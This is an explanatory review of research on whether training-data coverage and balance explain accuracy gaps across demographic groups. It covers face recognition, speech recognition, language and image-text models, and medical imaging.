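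The matchers were tested on four groups of photographs to measure how often each one recognized two images of the same person when it allowed 1 false match in 100,000. When the matchers were trained on the large balanced sets, accuracy was higher for men than for women in 22 of 24 comparisons. It was higher for women in one, and the other was a tie, with almost complete failure for both sexes.

The next table shows the five equal-sized mixes for the best combination of training collection and loss function. The test photographs come from MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style images. The gap is men's accuracy minus women's, in percentage points.

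| Women's share of training data | White men | White women | Gap | African American men | African American women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 | 99.81% | 97.88% | 1.93 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 | 99.78% | 98.58% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 | 99.72% | 98.44% | 1.28 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 | 94.79% | 98.35% | −3.56 |

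With balanced data, the matcher failed to recognize 2.55% of the pairs of white women and 0.76% of the pairs of white men. Its error rate was more than three times as high for women, but the gaps look small because accuracy is high.

For this combination, the training set with 75% women came closest to equal accuracy on all four groups of test photographs. (According to the paper's abstract, a mostly male set minimizes the gap, but the tables and conclusion give 75% female.) The gap changes sign between 75% and 100% women, so some mix in that range would probably equalize accuracy on the MORPH photographs. The composition of the training data therefore affects the gap, but training on equal numbers of women and men does not make accuracy equal.

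When the share of women in the training data rose from 50% to 75%, accuracy rose by only 0.12 points for white women and fell by 0.65 points for white men, so most of the narrowing between them came from worse results for men. The change was more useful for African Americans, with a gain of 0.41 points for women and a loss of 0.29 for men. On a harder test with celebrity images and video from the web, the same change lowered accuracy for both sexes, by 2.9 points for women and 13.5 for men.

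Photographs of each sex also improved accuracy for the other, consistent with the shared term in Rolf and colleagues' formula. Training only on women gave the best accuracy for women in 6 of 24 comparisons, while training only on men gave the best accuracy for men in 20 of 24. Balancing the full collection meant discarding almost half of the images of men. In the best combination, this raised the error rate for white women from 0.61% to 0.91%, even though all the images of women were kept.

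Balancing did help with a weaker set-up, which used the smaller collection and a standard loss function. Removing men from the training data raised accuracy from 70.1% to 84.8% for African American women and from 91.4% to 94.6% for African American men, cutting the gap by more than half. Albiero and colleagues conclude that balance tends to help women when the loss function and dataset are not the best available, but that a larger, mostly male dataset works better when both are.

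These experiments test balance more directly than coverage. The researchers did not collect photographs of more women, so a much larger and more varied collection might still narrow the gap. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* provides some evidence on this, reporting that a later version of ArcFace, trained on the newer Glint-360K dataset, was more accurate overall but still had the same demographic differences.

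### Hair, beards and visible faces

The test photographs might account for the gap between men and women if the training mix does not. In an experiment described in the Florida and Notre Dame review, researchers used software to mark which pixels in each image showed the face. In the MORPH photographs, the face filled 25% to 45% of the image for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, largely because women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces. The researchers masked the outer parts of every image and matched each photograph of a woman with one of a man that showed a similar area of face.

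After this step, the rate of false non-matches was about the same for women as for men, or slightly lower, among both white and African American people. It remained somewhat higher for women in a set of Asian celebrities. The matcher was still the version of ArcFace trained mostly on men. But the gap in false matches remained, because the matcher still scored photographs of two different women as more similar than photographs of two different men.

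In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) suggest that beards explain much of that remaining gap. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so facial hair makes men easier to tell apart. Baldness has a similar effect. The researchers removed photographs of people who were bald or had facial hair, then paired images of women and men whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture.

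They measured the gap as the distance between the women's and men's score distributions, with zero meaning equal averages. After they matched hairstyles, the distance for pairs of different people fell 75% for African Americans, from 0.509 to 0.129, but only 24% for white people in MORPH, from 0.246 to 0.185. For pairs of the same person, it almost disappeared in both groups. Bhatta and colleagues found a similar pattern with a matcher trained on balanced data. Before the hairstyles were matched, that matcher had not been consistently fairer than ArcFace.

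After filtering, the African American comparison used 2,127 images of each sex, out of more than 80,000, and the white comparison used 684 of each. To check whether small samples could explain the results, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the same size. For pairs of different African Americans, the random samples had an average distance of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance is very unlikely to explain the observed distance of 0.129. The results for pairs of the same person are less certain because few such pairs remained and the random samples varied widely.

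The hairstyle study identifies a likely cause of the gap but not a practical fix, since an airport or a police force cannot restrict its cameras to clean-shaven men and women with matching hair. In ordinary use, women would still get more false matches at a shared threshold. The study changed only the test images, so it does not show whether training on more varied hairstyles would help. It does show that a gap in test results does not by itself imply a shortage of women in the training data.

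### Skin tone and false matches

Most studies find that African Americans have more false matches than white people at the same threshold. Skin tone may not fully explain this difference, although news reports have often attributed it to darker skin. The African American and white people in these datasets may also differ in face shape and hairstyle, and the training data may cover them unequally.

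*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes how Krishnapriya and colleagues tried to isolate skin tone by looking only at African American men in MORPH. Among pairs of photographs of different men, they compared those with high similarity scores, which were most likely to cause false matches, with those that had typical scores. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common among the high-scoring pairs. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph, and at least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the images. For both matchers tested, the ratings differed only slightly between the high-scoring and typical pairs.

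A follow-up study addressed a possible flaw in those ratings. Bright lighting can make a person's skin look several shades lighter, so the researchers corrected the colors in each photograph using its standard gray background. They collected new ratings from six people and an automated method. Again they found no clear shift towards darker skin in the pairs most likely to cause false matches.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that darker skin means more false matches. But it covers a narrow range of skin tones, because almost none of the men had skin in the two lightest categories. It also does not rule out poor coverage as a cause, since a matcher trained on few African American faces might confuse African American men with one another whatever their exact skin tone.

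### NIST's tests and the case for data

NIST's demographic tests are the best evidence that training data matter more than these experiments might suggest. In 2019, the agency published results for 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false match rates were 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST regularly found the highest rates among African American women.

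Some algorithms developed in East Asia did not have the usual excess of false matches on East Asian faces, so the excess can't be due to those faces being inherently harder to tell apart. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an earlier study in which Western and Asian recognition systems each tended to do better on their own populations.

Different training data are a plausible explanation, because a developer in East Asia probably has easier access to photographs of East Asian people. NIST did not test this, and listed "analyze cause and effect" among the things it had not done. Developers in different countries may also choose different network designs or tune their systems on different faces.

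The East Asian result is compatible with the experiments on men and women. Women already made up a third of the images in the larger of Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer's two collections, which had 1.9 million photographs of more than 22,000 women. Accuracy may level off once a group has that much data, so that changing its share makes little difference. Both collections were mainly of white faces, so groups with far fewer photographs could still gain much from better coverage.

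NIST found a different pattern for false non-matches. White people had more of them than African Americans did in mugshot-quality photographs, but fewer in lower-quality ones. Which group had the higher error rate therefore depended partly on photograph quality, which a developer can't correct just by adding people to the training set.

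## Has far more training data closed gaps in speech, language and image-text models?

The face experiments used collections of at most a few million photographs. Speech recognizers, language models and image-text models usually learn from far more data, much of it gathered from the web. More data overall does not necessarily mean better coverage of a particular group. If a developer collects ten times as much data in the same way, each group has about ten times as many examples, but its share stays the same. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, a gap should then shrink towards the difference between the groups' error floors.

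### Five speech recognizers in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender, and measured the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words added) ÷ words in the human transcript

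The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%. If transcripts with error rates above 50% are considered unusable, the systems failed on 23% of recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of recordings of white speakers.

Recognizers of that period combined an acoustic model, which learned from audio how words sound, with a language model, which learned from text which words tend to follow one another. The companies' language models were not public, so Koenecke and colleagues tried three public ones, including GPT-2. All three predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the overall gap. The researchers then compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker had said identical words, such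 as "and my mother was a".

| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Since the words were identical, the problem probably lay in the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a recognizer on more such audio.

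Dialect seems to matter more than race itself. African American English has its own regular pronunciation and grammar, and some Black Americans use it more than others. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest of its features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where the Black speakers used the most, it was 38%. The Princeville interviews were also older and recorded on cassette tape, which may account for some of the difference.

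### Speech systems since 2021

Later speech recognizers learned from much more audio, such as the 680,000 hours of labeled speech used to train OpenAI's Whisper. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

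The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the eight sets, and it narrowed reliably over time in only two. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with the most recent releases and was back to its four-year average of 9.2 points with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual.

Some systems were far worse than earlier ones for particular accents. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one set of short sentences, its error rate for English speakers with an accent influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper. Developers could easily miss such a failure, because only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent diversity.

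The study covers only 16 systems, so a slow improvement would be hard to detect, and the systems differ in much besides their data. It therefore doesn't establish whether more recordings of Nkore or Vietnamese speakers would help. It is stronger evidence that increasing the total amount of speech does not reliably help these speakers.

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied how two features of the dialect affect speech recognition. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", or shorten the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". They tested five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while shortened endings mainly caused mistakes in the shortened word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same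 model made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the extra errors from either feature.

The missing verb is a matter of grammar, so pronunciation may not be the whole problem. Koenecke and colleagues had found a hint of this. GPT-2 predicted the Black speakers' words well overall, but it gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor".

There is less evidence about the effect of deliberately collecting speech from particular dialects. Mojarad and Tang cite an experiment on Irish in which researchers balanced the training data across dialects, and the recognizer still worked better for some dialects than for others. Face matchers trained on equal numbers of men and women also remained more accurate for one group than the other.

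### Varieties of English in language models

Collecting more web text may not add much text in a minority dialect. Mojarad and Tang cite estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported an early test using Gopher, a family of language models from DeepMind. Every size of Gopher predicted tweets associated with African American English less well than tweets associated with white Americans. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap remained.

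Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, carried out a much larger test. They trained 255 models on three collections of text and measured how well each predicted written English from the United States and ten other places. For each place, they fitted a simple formula:

error on local English ÷ error on US English = γ × (compute)^Δβ

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. The number γ sets the initial gap. As compute grows, the gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

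Error fell for every variety of English as compute grew, but not equally fast.

| Variety | Relative gap with US English, per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | Narrows by 0 to 0.1 points |
| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

These rates correlated closely (0.82 to 0.84 across the ten places) with the number of English speakers online in each place when researchers collected the test texts. That number is a rough stand-in for how much of the web's text comes from there. The size of the initial gap had no clear relation to the number of speakers online. Coverage therefore seems to affect how much a group gains from scale more than it affects the size of the group's initial gap.

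Held and colleagues also increased the amount of text and the size of the model separately. When they trained a model of fixed size on more text, the relative gaps stayed almost the same. When they enlarged the model but kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps shifted much as they had when both grew. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses such evidence to suggest that data may not be the main cause of uneven scaling. But the effects of data and model size are hard to separate, because a larger model can learn more from the text it has, which probably helps most where there is plenty of text.

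The test of text alone is also limited because it used a small model, with 40 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the extra text had the same mix as before. Held and colleagues leave open whether adding text specifically from Nigeria or Sri Lanka would reverse the trend. A constant relative gap also shrinks in absolute terms as error falls. If error on US English falls from 1.2 to 0.8 while error on Nigerian English stays 5% higher, the difference falls from 0.06 to 0.04.

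Gaps in prediction error do not necessarily carry over to the answers people get. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models answered questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, less accurately in some varieties of English than in others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with Standard American English.

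| Variety | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Appalachian English | 11.1 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Indian English | 18.5 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Singaporean English | 21.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

These figures probably overstate the gaps. They cover only questions the model had answered correctly in Standard American English, so a change of wording could lower the score but never raise it. The losses are much smaller for the two larger models than for Gemma 2B. *DialectLLM* (2026) similarly reports that performance on dialect tasks rose with model size and then leveled off among the largest models.

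A gap can also shrink without new training data. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o's score gap between standard English and African American English fell from 0.116 to 0.043 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking models to rephrase the question in standard English first did not remove the gap. GPT-4o and the models in the table are far weaker than current ones, so today's gaps may differ considerably in size.

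### Many languages in one model

The amount of text varies much more between languages than between varieties of English. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2025) covers more than 100 models trained on 23 languages from five language families. Performance followed a formula based on the total amount of training text, the size of the model and each language's share of that text. The best shares for models with 85 million parameters also worked well for models 14 times as large, so developers can use small models to find a good mix before training a large one.

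Other evidence links performance to the amount of text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that the number of people who use a language predicts accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. That would be surprising if gaps arose mainly because some languages are inherently harder. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), models' results for a region followed a scaling law more closely when the region's large cities appeared more often in a sample of training text, with a rank correlation of 0.8. However, counting mentions of ten cities per region is a crude measure of coverage.

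Text in one language can help a model with a related one, since the two may share words and grammar. But Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, describe a "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse at all of them because they compete for its limited capacity. Languages with little text tend to suffer most. If competition for capacity were the only effect, enlarging a model should help small groups most. Held and colleagues found the opposite for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English, although varieties of one language may compete less than separate languages do.

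### Tokenization

Before a language model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units called tokens. Developers usually fix the list of possible tokens before they train the model. In a common method, they start with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the most common adjacent pairs in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts remain split into several tokens.

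In an extreme case, the sample contains only English. The question "Where is the station?" then takes five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The same question in Hindi, "स्टेशन कहाँ है?", takes 39. Its 12 Devanagari characters, counting vowel signs and other marks, take 36 tokens because the usual encoding stores each character as three bytes and each byte takes one token. The two spaces and the question mark take the other three.

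A service that charges by the token would charge a Hindi speaker almost eight times as much for this question. Models can also handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so a Hindi speaker would reach the limit with a much shorter document. Real tokenizers learn from samples that include other languages, so the difference is usually smaller.

Training the model on more Hindi text would make it better at predicting these fragments, but the sentence would still take 39 tokens. To change that, the developer has to rebuild the tokenizer with more Hindi in its sample and retrain at least part of the model. Unless the list of tokens grows, any token added for Hindi replaces one for another language. Better coverage can therefore help here too, but only in the tokenizer's sample, which a count of the model's training examples doesn't include.

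### Balancing images and captions

CLIP models learn from web images and their captions to measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. A user can classify a photograph by giving the model several descriptions and choosing the best match. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-text pairs, to test the effects of balancing the data.

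The researchers measured two kinds of bias. The first is a general preference for one gender, such as matching pictures of objects to "man" more often than to "woman". The second is a link between gender and occupation, such as associating nurses with women. Neither is a gap in error rates, but the researchers tested the same remedy. To balance the data, they discarded about 10% of the examples so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was no longer correlated with occupation.

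Training on more examples made little difference to the general preference, but balancing the data reduced it, even when only the last tenth of the training used balanced data. Longer training on the original data strengthened the link with occupations. Balancing weakened that link only gradually, depending on how much of the training used balanced data.

The researchers also tried balancing with SigLIP, a newer design trained on 10 billion examples with stricter quality filters. They showed the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points, between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman.

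| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing reduced the largest difference by 12% to 28%, so most of it remained. One likely reason is that a model can learn the link between gender and occupation indirectly. For example, if machines appear with men elsewhere in the data, the model may still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines. The researchers also tried to remove such indirect links, using a list that included computers and briefcases. In the CLIP models, this reduced the general preference for one gender but made balancing less effective at weakening the link between gender and occupation.

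Balancing the training data made the original CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. The SigLIP model improved slightly at both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing but conclude that it is not enough by itself.

### From 400 million images to 2 billion

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared CLIP models trained on two public datasets, LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B. They gave each model portraits of 597 people, all in the same gray T-shirt, and eight labels to choose from, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the share of men whose portraits the models labeled "criminal". ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three models.

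| Model | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B | Gap, 400M | Gap, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% | 10.2 | 46.2 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% | 4.3 | 16.1 |

With the larger dataset, the two smaller models used the label less often, but the largest used it far more. In ViT-B-32, the label became less common for both Black and white men, but the gap between them more than quadrupled because its use fell much more for white men.

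These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the later dataset also includes looser matches between images and captions, and the length of training may have differed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or wording could reverse the findings. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites separate work in which the same change of dataset doubled gender skew and increased race skew. Together, these studies are good evidence that adding scraped images does not reliably narrow gaps, but they only weakly support the claim that size itself widens them.

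### Do scaling laws fail for some groups?

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how performance improves with more data, larger models or more compute. Diaz and Madaio argue that they may not hold for everyone. Any measure of performance depends on whose data the test contains. As datasets and user bases grow, they include more subgroups, which may disagree about what a good output is. This makes a single measure more likely to conflict with what some subgroups want. Performance could then keep improving on that measure while getting worse for some people.

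A larger training set does not by itself add subgroups to the test, which weakens the argument. If a developer trains on ten times as much text but keeps the old test, the scaling law may continue to hold for the people that test covers. The argument works better for systems that also reach new users as they grow.

Held and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the claim, since error fell for all the varieties of English they tested. But the results support a weaker version, because relative gaps widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka, which the average did not show. In speech recognition, performance has sometimes declined. Metzger and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen leads a public ranking with an error rate of about 5%, but that its error rate on Nkore-accented English was 10 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper. In image-text models, *On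 Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that moving to LAION-2B raised accuracy on a standard image-recognition test by 1.5 points but halved the score for "human being" on portraits of people.

All these studies apply the same measure to every group, so they do not test Diaz and Madaio's claim that groups may need different measures. In speech recognition, for example, some speakers may want a transcript to keep "he a pastor" as they said it, while others may prefer "he's a pastor", and word error rate counts one of them as a mistake. Koenecke and colleagues faced a similar choice when they changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts because none of the recognizers used "aks". More recordings could help a system recognize the word, but people would still have to decide how to write it.

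## Why does balancing the training set sometimes change nothing?

Developers sometimes change a group's share of the training data and find that the model works no better or worse for that group. Alloula and colleagues studied when this happens and why. They took models trained for a task on a random sample of examples, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 11 mixes of two subgroups. They raised one subgroup's share in steps from 0% to 100% and kept the total number of examples the same.

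The tasks were to tell even digits from odd ones, find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, and detect toxic online comments. The researchers retrained either the whole model or only its last layer, which turns the features extracted from an image or text into a yes-or-no answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a subgroup gained, on average, as its share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, estimated from straight lines fitted to the results.

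| Data | Subgroups | Whole model retrained | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | White and non-white patients | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| | Patients under and over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | Side and front views | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Women and men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Patients under and over 50 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| | Different image sources | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | Mention gender or not | 2.3 | 0.1 |
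| | Mention sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |

The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, a gain of up to 14 points. The mix of women and men made almost no difference to the results on chest X-rays, but it did affect those on skin lesions. Splitting the data at random changed results by up to 1 point, so the smallest figures in the table are probably noise.

Even the models fine-tuned without any women had initially been trained on X-rays of women. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, changing the mix had an effect up to about ten times as large as when they retrained only the last layer.

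Changing the mix is also a different test from collecting more data. When the total is fixed, each extra X-ray of a woman replaces one of a man. If women's results stay the same, an X-ray of a man must be about as useful for diagnosing women as an X-ray of a woman. More X-rays of either sex might still improve the results for both, because the term in Rolf and colleagues' formula that depends on the total number of examples could be large.

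### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues found that three traits of a group did not consistently predict the effect of increasing its share of the training data. The traits were scarcity in the original data, poor model performance, and very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, and developers often expect a larger share to help groups with any of them. A group's original share had no significant correlation with the effect in any of the three real-world datasets. The model's starting accuracy for a group correlated closely with the effect for online comments (0.93) and moderately for X-rays (0.52), but hardly at all for skin lesions (0.06). An imbalance of positive and negative cases predicted the effect well only for comments.

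The researchers propose a different explanation, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer bases its answer on that list. Suppose women with fluid around their lungs have similar representations to men with the same condition, and healthy women have similar representations to healthy men. The last layer can then learn the same rule from either sex, but if the representations differ between the sexes, it needs examples of both.

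In the digit task, for example, the digits were red or green, and color has nothing to do with whether a number is even. A model fine-tuned only on red digits also worked on green ones. But accuracy on digits below 5 dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data included few of them, and the same was true of the higher digits. The low and high digits were about twice as far apart in the model's representations as the red and green ones. All the groups had equal shares of the initial data, equal starting accuracy and equal numbers of odd and even digits, so these usual predictors could not explain the difference.

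Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the mix can matter. Let ε be the total variation distance between two groups' representations, measured among examples with the same correct answer. This is the largest difference between the groups in the share of examples that fall within any one set of representations. For two models that share a representation but have last layers trained on different mixes,

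change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute values, and accuracy here is the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases. The last layer classifies some representations as "yes" and the rest as "no", so its accuracy for one group can differ from its accuracy for everyone by at most ε. This limit applies to both models, which gives 2ε, and the last term accounts for any difference in their overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the training mix can move women's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

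The theorem assumes a fixed representation, so it doesn't cover retraining the whole model. It also sets only an upper limit, so well-separated groups may still gain nothing from a larger share. For most subgroups, the estimated limit was below 25 points, while retraining the last layer changed results by 2 points or less. For skin lesions, the limit was above 50 points even for random splits, because small test sets inflate the measured distance. The researchers also measured the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only in combinations of numbers. The estimated limits are therefore not guarantees.

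The experiments also support the hypothesis in cases the theorem doesn't cover. When the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to the mix ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They also trained an X-ray model to make the groups' representations more alike. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average effect of changing the mix fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have become less sensitive to the mix partly because it was worse at the task.

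In a case study, Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation could guide data collection, using two general-purpose radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both models, the representations differed most by image type, such as front or side view, then by age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing image types would help more than balancing gender or race. Balancing by view or by type of scanner raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

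A developer could run this check before paying for new data, but the check does not identify the best mix. The researchers also warn that others could misuse their results to justify not investing in data on marginalized groups.

### Women in chest X-ray data

Other chest X-ray studies found that the mix of women and men does matter for some diseases. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) found a strong link between the sex balance of the training data and the performance gap. But results for some groups remained poor even when the researchers trained only on patients from the same group.

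One proposed reason is anatomy. Breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes X-rays of women harder to read even for radiologists, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). If this is why a model performs worse on women, training it on more X-rays of women might not close the gap.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether anatomy explains performance gaps between men and women in two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. They trained models on equal-sized sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using one image per patient. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the models did better on men in the NIH data even when all the training patients were women. In CheXpert, the pattern reversed. A purely anatomical cause should have produced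 similar gaps in both datasets.

The researchers then cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Overall performance fell slightly, but the gap remained. They also trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. For pneumothorax, large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH images, regardless of the training dataset. Something about the NIH images or their labels seems to cause much of the gap, and adding women to the training set would not change that.

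Faulty labels are one possibility. Software had extracted the diagnoses from written reports, and it could record "no change from previous" as "no finding" even if the patient was still ill. Another is chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models were less likely to detect a collapsed lung in patients without a drain. If women and men in a dataset have drains at different rates, this could create a performance gap between them. Weng and colleagues did not identify the cause.

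Balancing can still help. In the paper's own experiments, the share of women in the training set strongly affected the results for some diseases, and the paper cites a comparison in which balancing the groups was still one of the best ways to reduce gaps. But its results show that a group's gap can remain even when that group makes up the whole training set.

### Kidneys and hearts

Training on a different group can even give slightly better results. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs on abdominal CT scans, using equal-sized training sets of only men or only women. They scored the models by how much their outlines overlapped with reference outlines. In one dataset, models trained only on men scored 1.25% higher on women's left kidneys than models trained only on women did. In another, training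 only on women reduced the score for men's kidneys by about 6%.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of organs in the training data matters more than the patients' sex. In the dataset where men's results fell, men's kidneys varied more in volume than women's (a standard deviation of 80 mL versus 69 mL), so a training set of men would include a wider range of kidneys. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because variety was clearly related to performance in only one of the two datasets.

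Representation appears to matter more in heart scans. Čevora and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which models that outline the heart on MRI scans did worse for racial groups that were under-represented in the training data. *Applications and implementation of generative artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (Marey, Serdysnki and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate heart MRI study by Puyol-Antón and colleagues, who examined sex and race and found that race was the main factor after they accounted for other differences between patients. These results are consistent with a lack of coverage, but comparing groups does not show what would happen if developers added more patients.

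The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with almost exclusively white participants, provides more direct evidence. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's formula for heart disease risk gave inaccurate predictions for non-white people. When researchers kept the same risk factors but re-estimated their weights using data from racially diverse groups, the formula predicted about equally well across racial groups, so better coverage seems to have been enough in this case.

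### Harder groups and simpler patterns

Equal numbers of examples do not make two groups equally easy to predict. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) trained models to identify people with depression from their tweets. The larger of their two datasets had 2,800 people, half of whom had posted that a doctor had diagnosed them with depression. The table shows the models' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

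| Group | Original mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The gap between white men and men of color fell from 0.38 to 0.20, but almost entirely because results for white men got worse. In most groups, people with depression used words such as "I" and "we" more often than others did, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among men of color. A model that relies on these words would therefore have less information about men of color.

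More data may still help even when balancing the groups doesn't. In the smaller dataset, error was still higher for people of color when each group had the same number of users, but the learning curves suggested that more data would help narrow the gap. The results are uncertain because the datasets contained few people of color and software inferred race from the tweets.

Training an easy group and a hard group together can make the gap wider than training them separately. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first. They measured it as

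amplification = gap after training on both groups together ÷ gap after training on each group separately

A value above 1 means that joint training widens the gap. In one experiment, the easy task was to distinguish flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard one was to distinguish medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The researchers combined them into a single task with equal numbers of images from each. The network eventually classified all its training images correctly, but on new images from the hard group it was still less accurate than when trained on that group alone.

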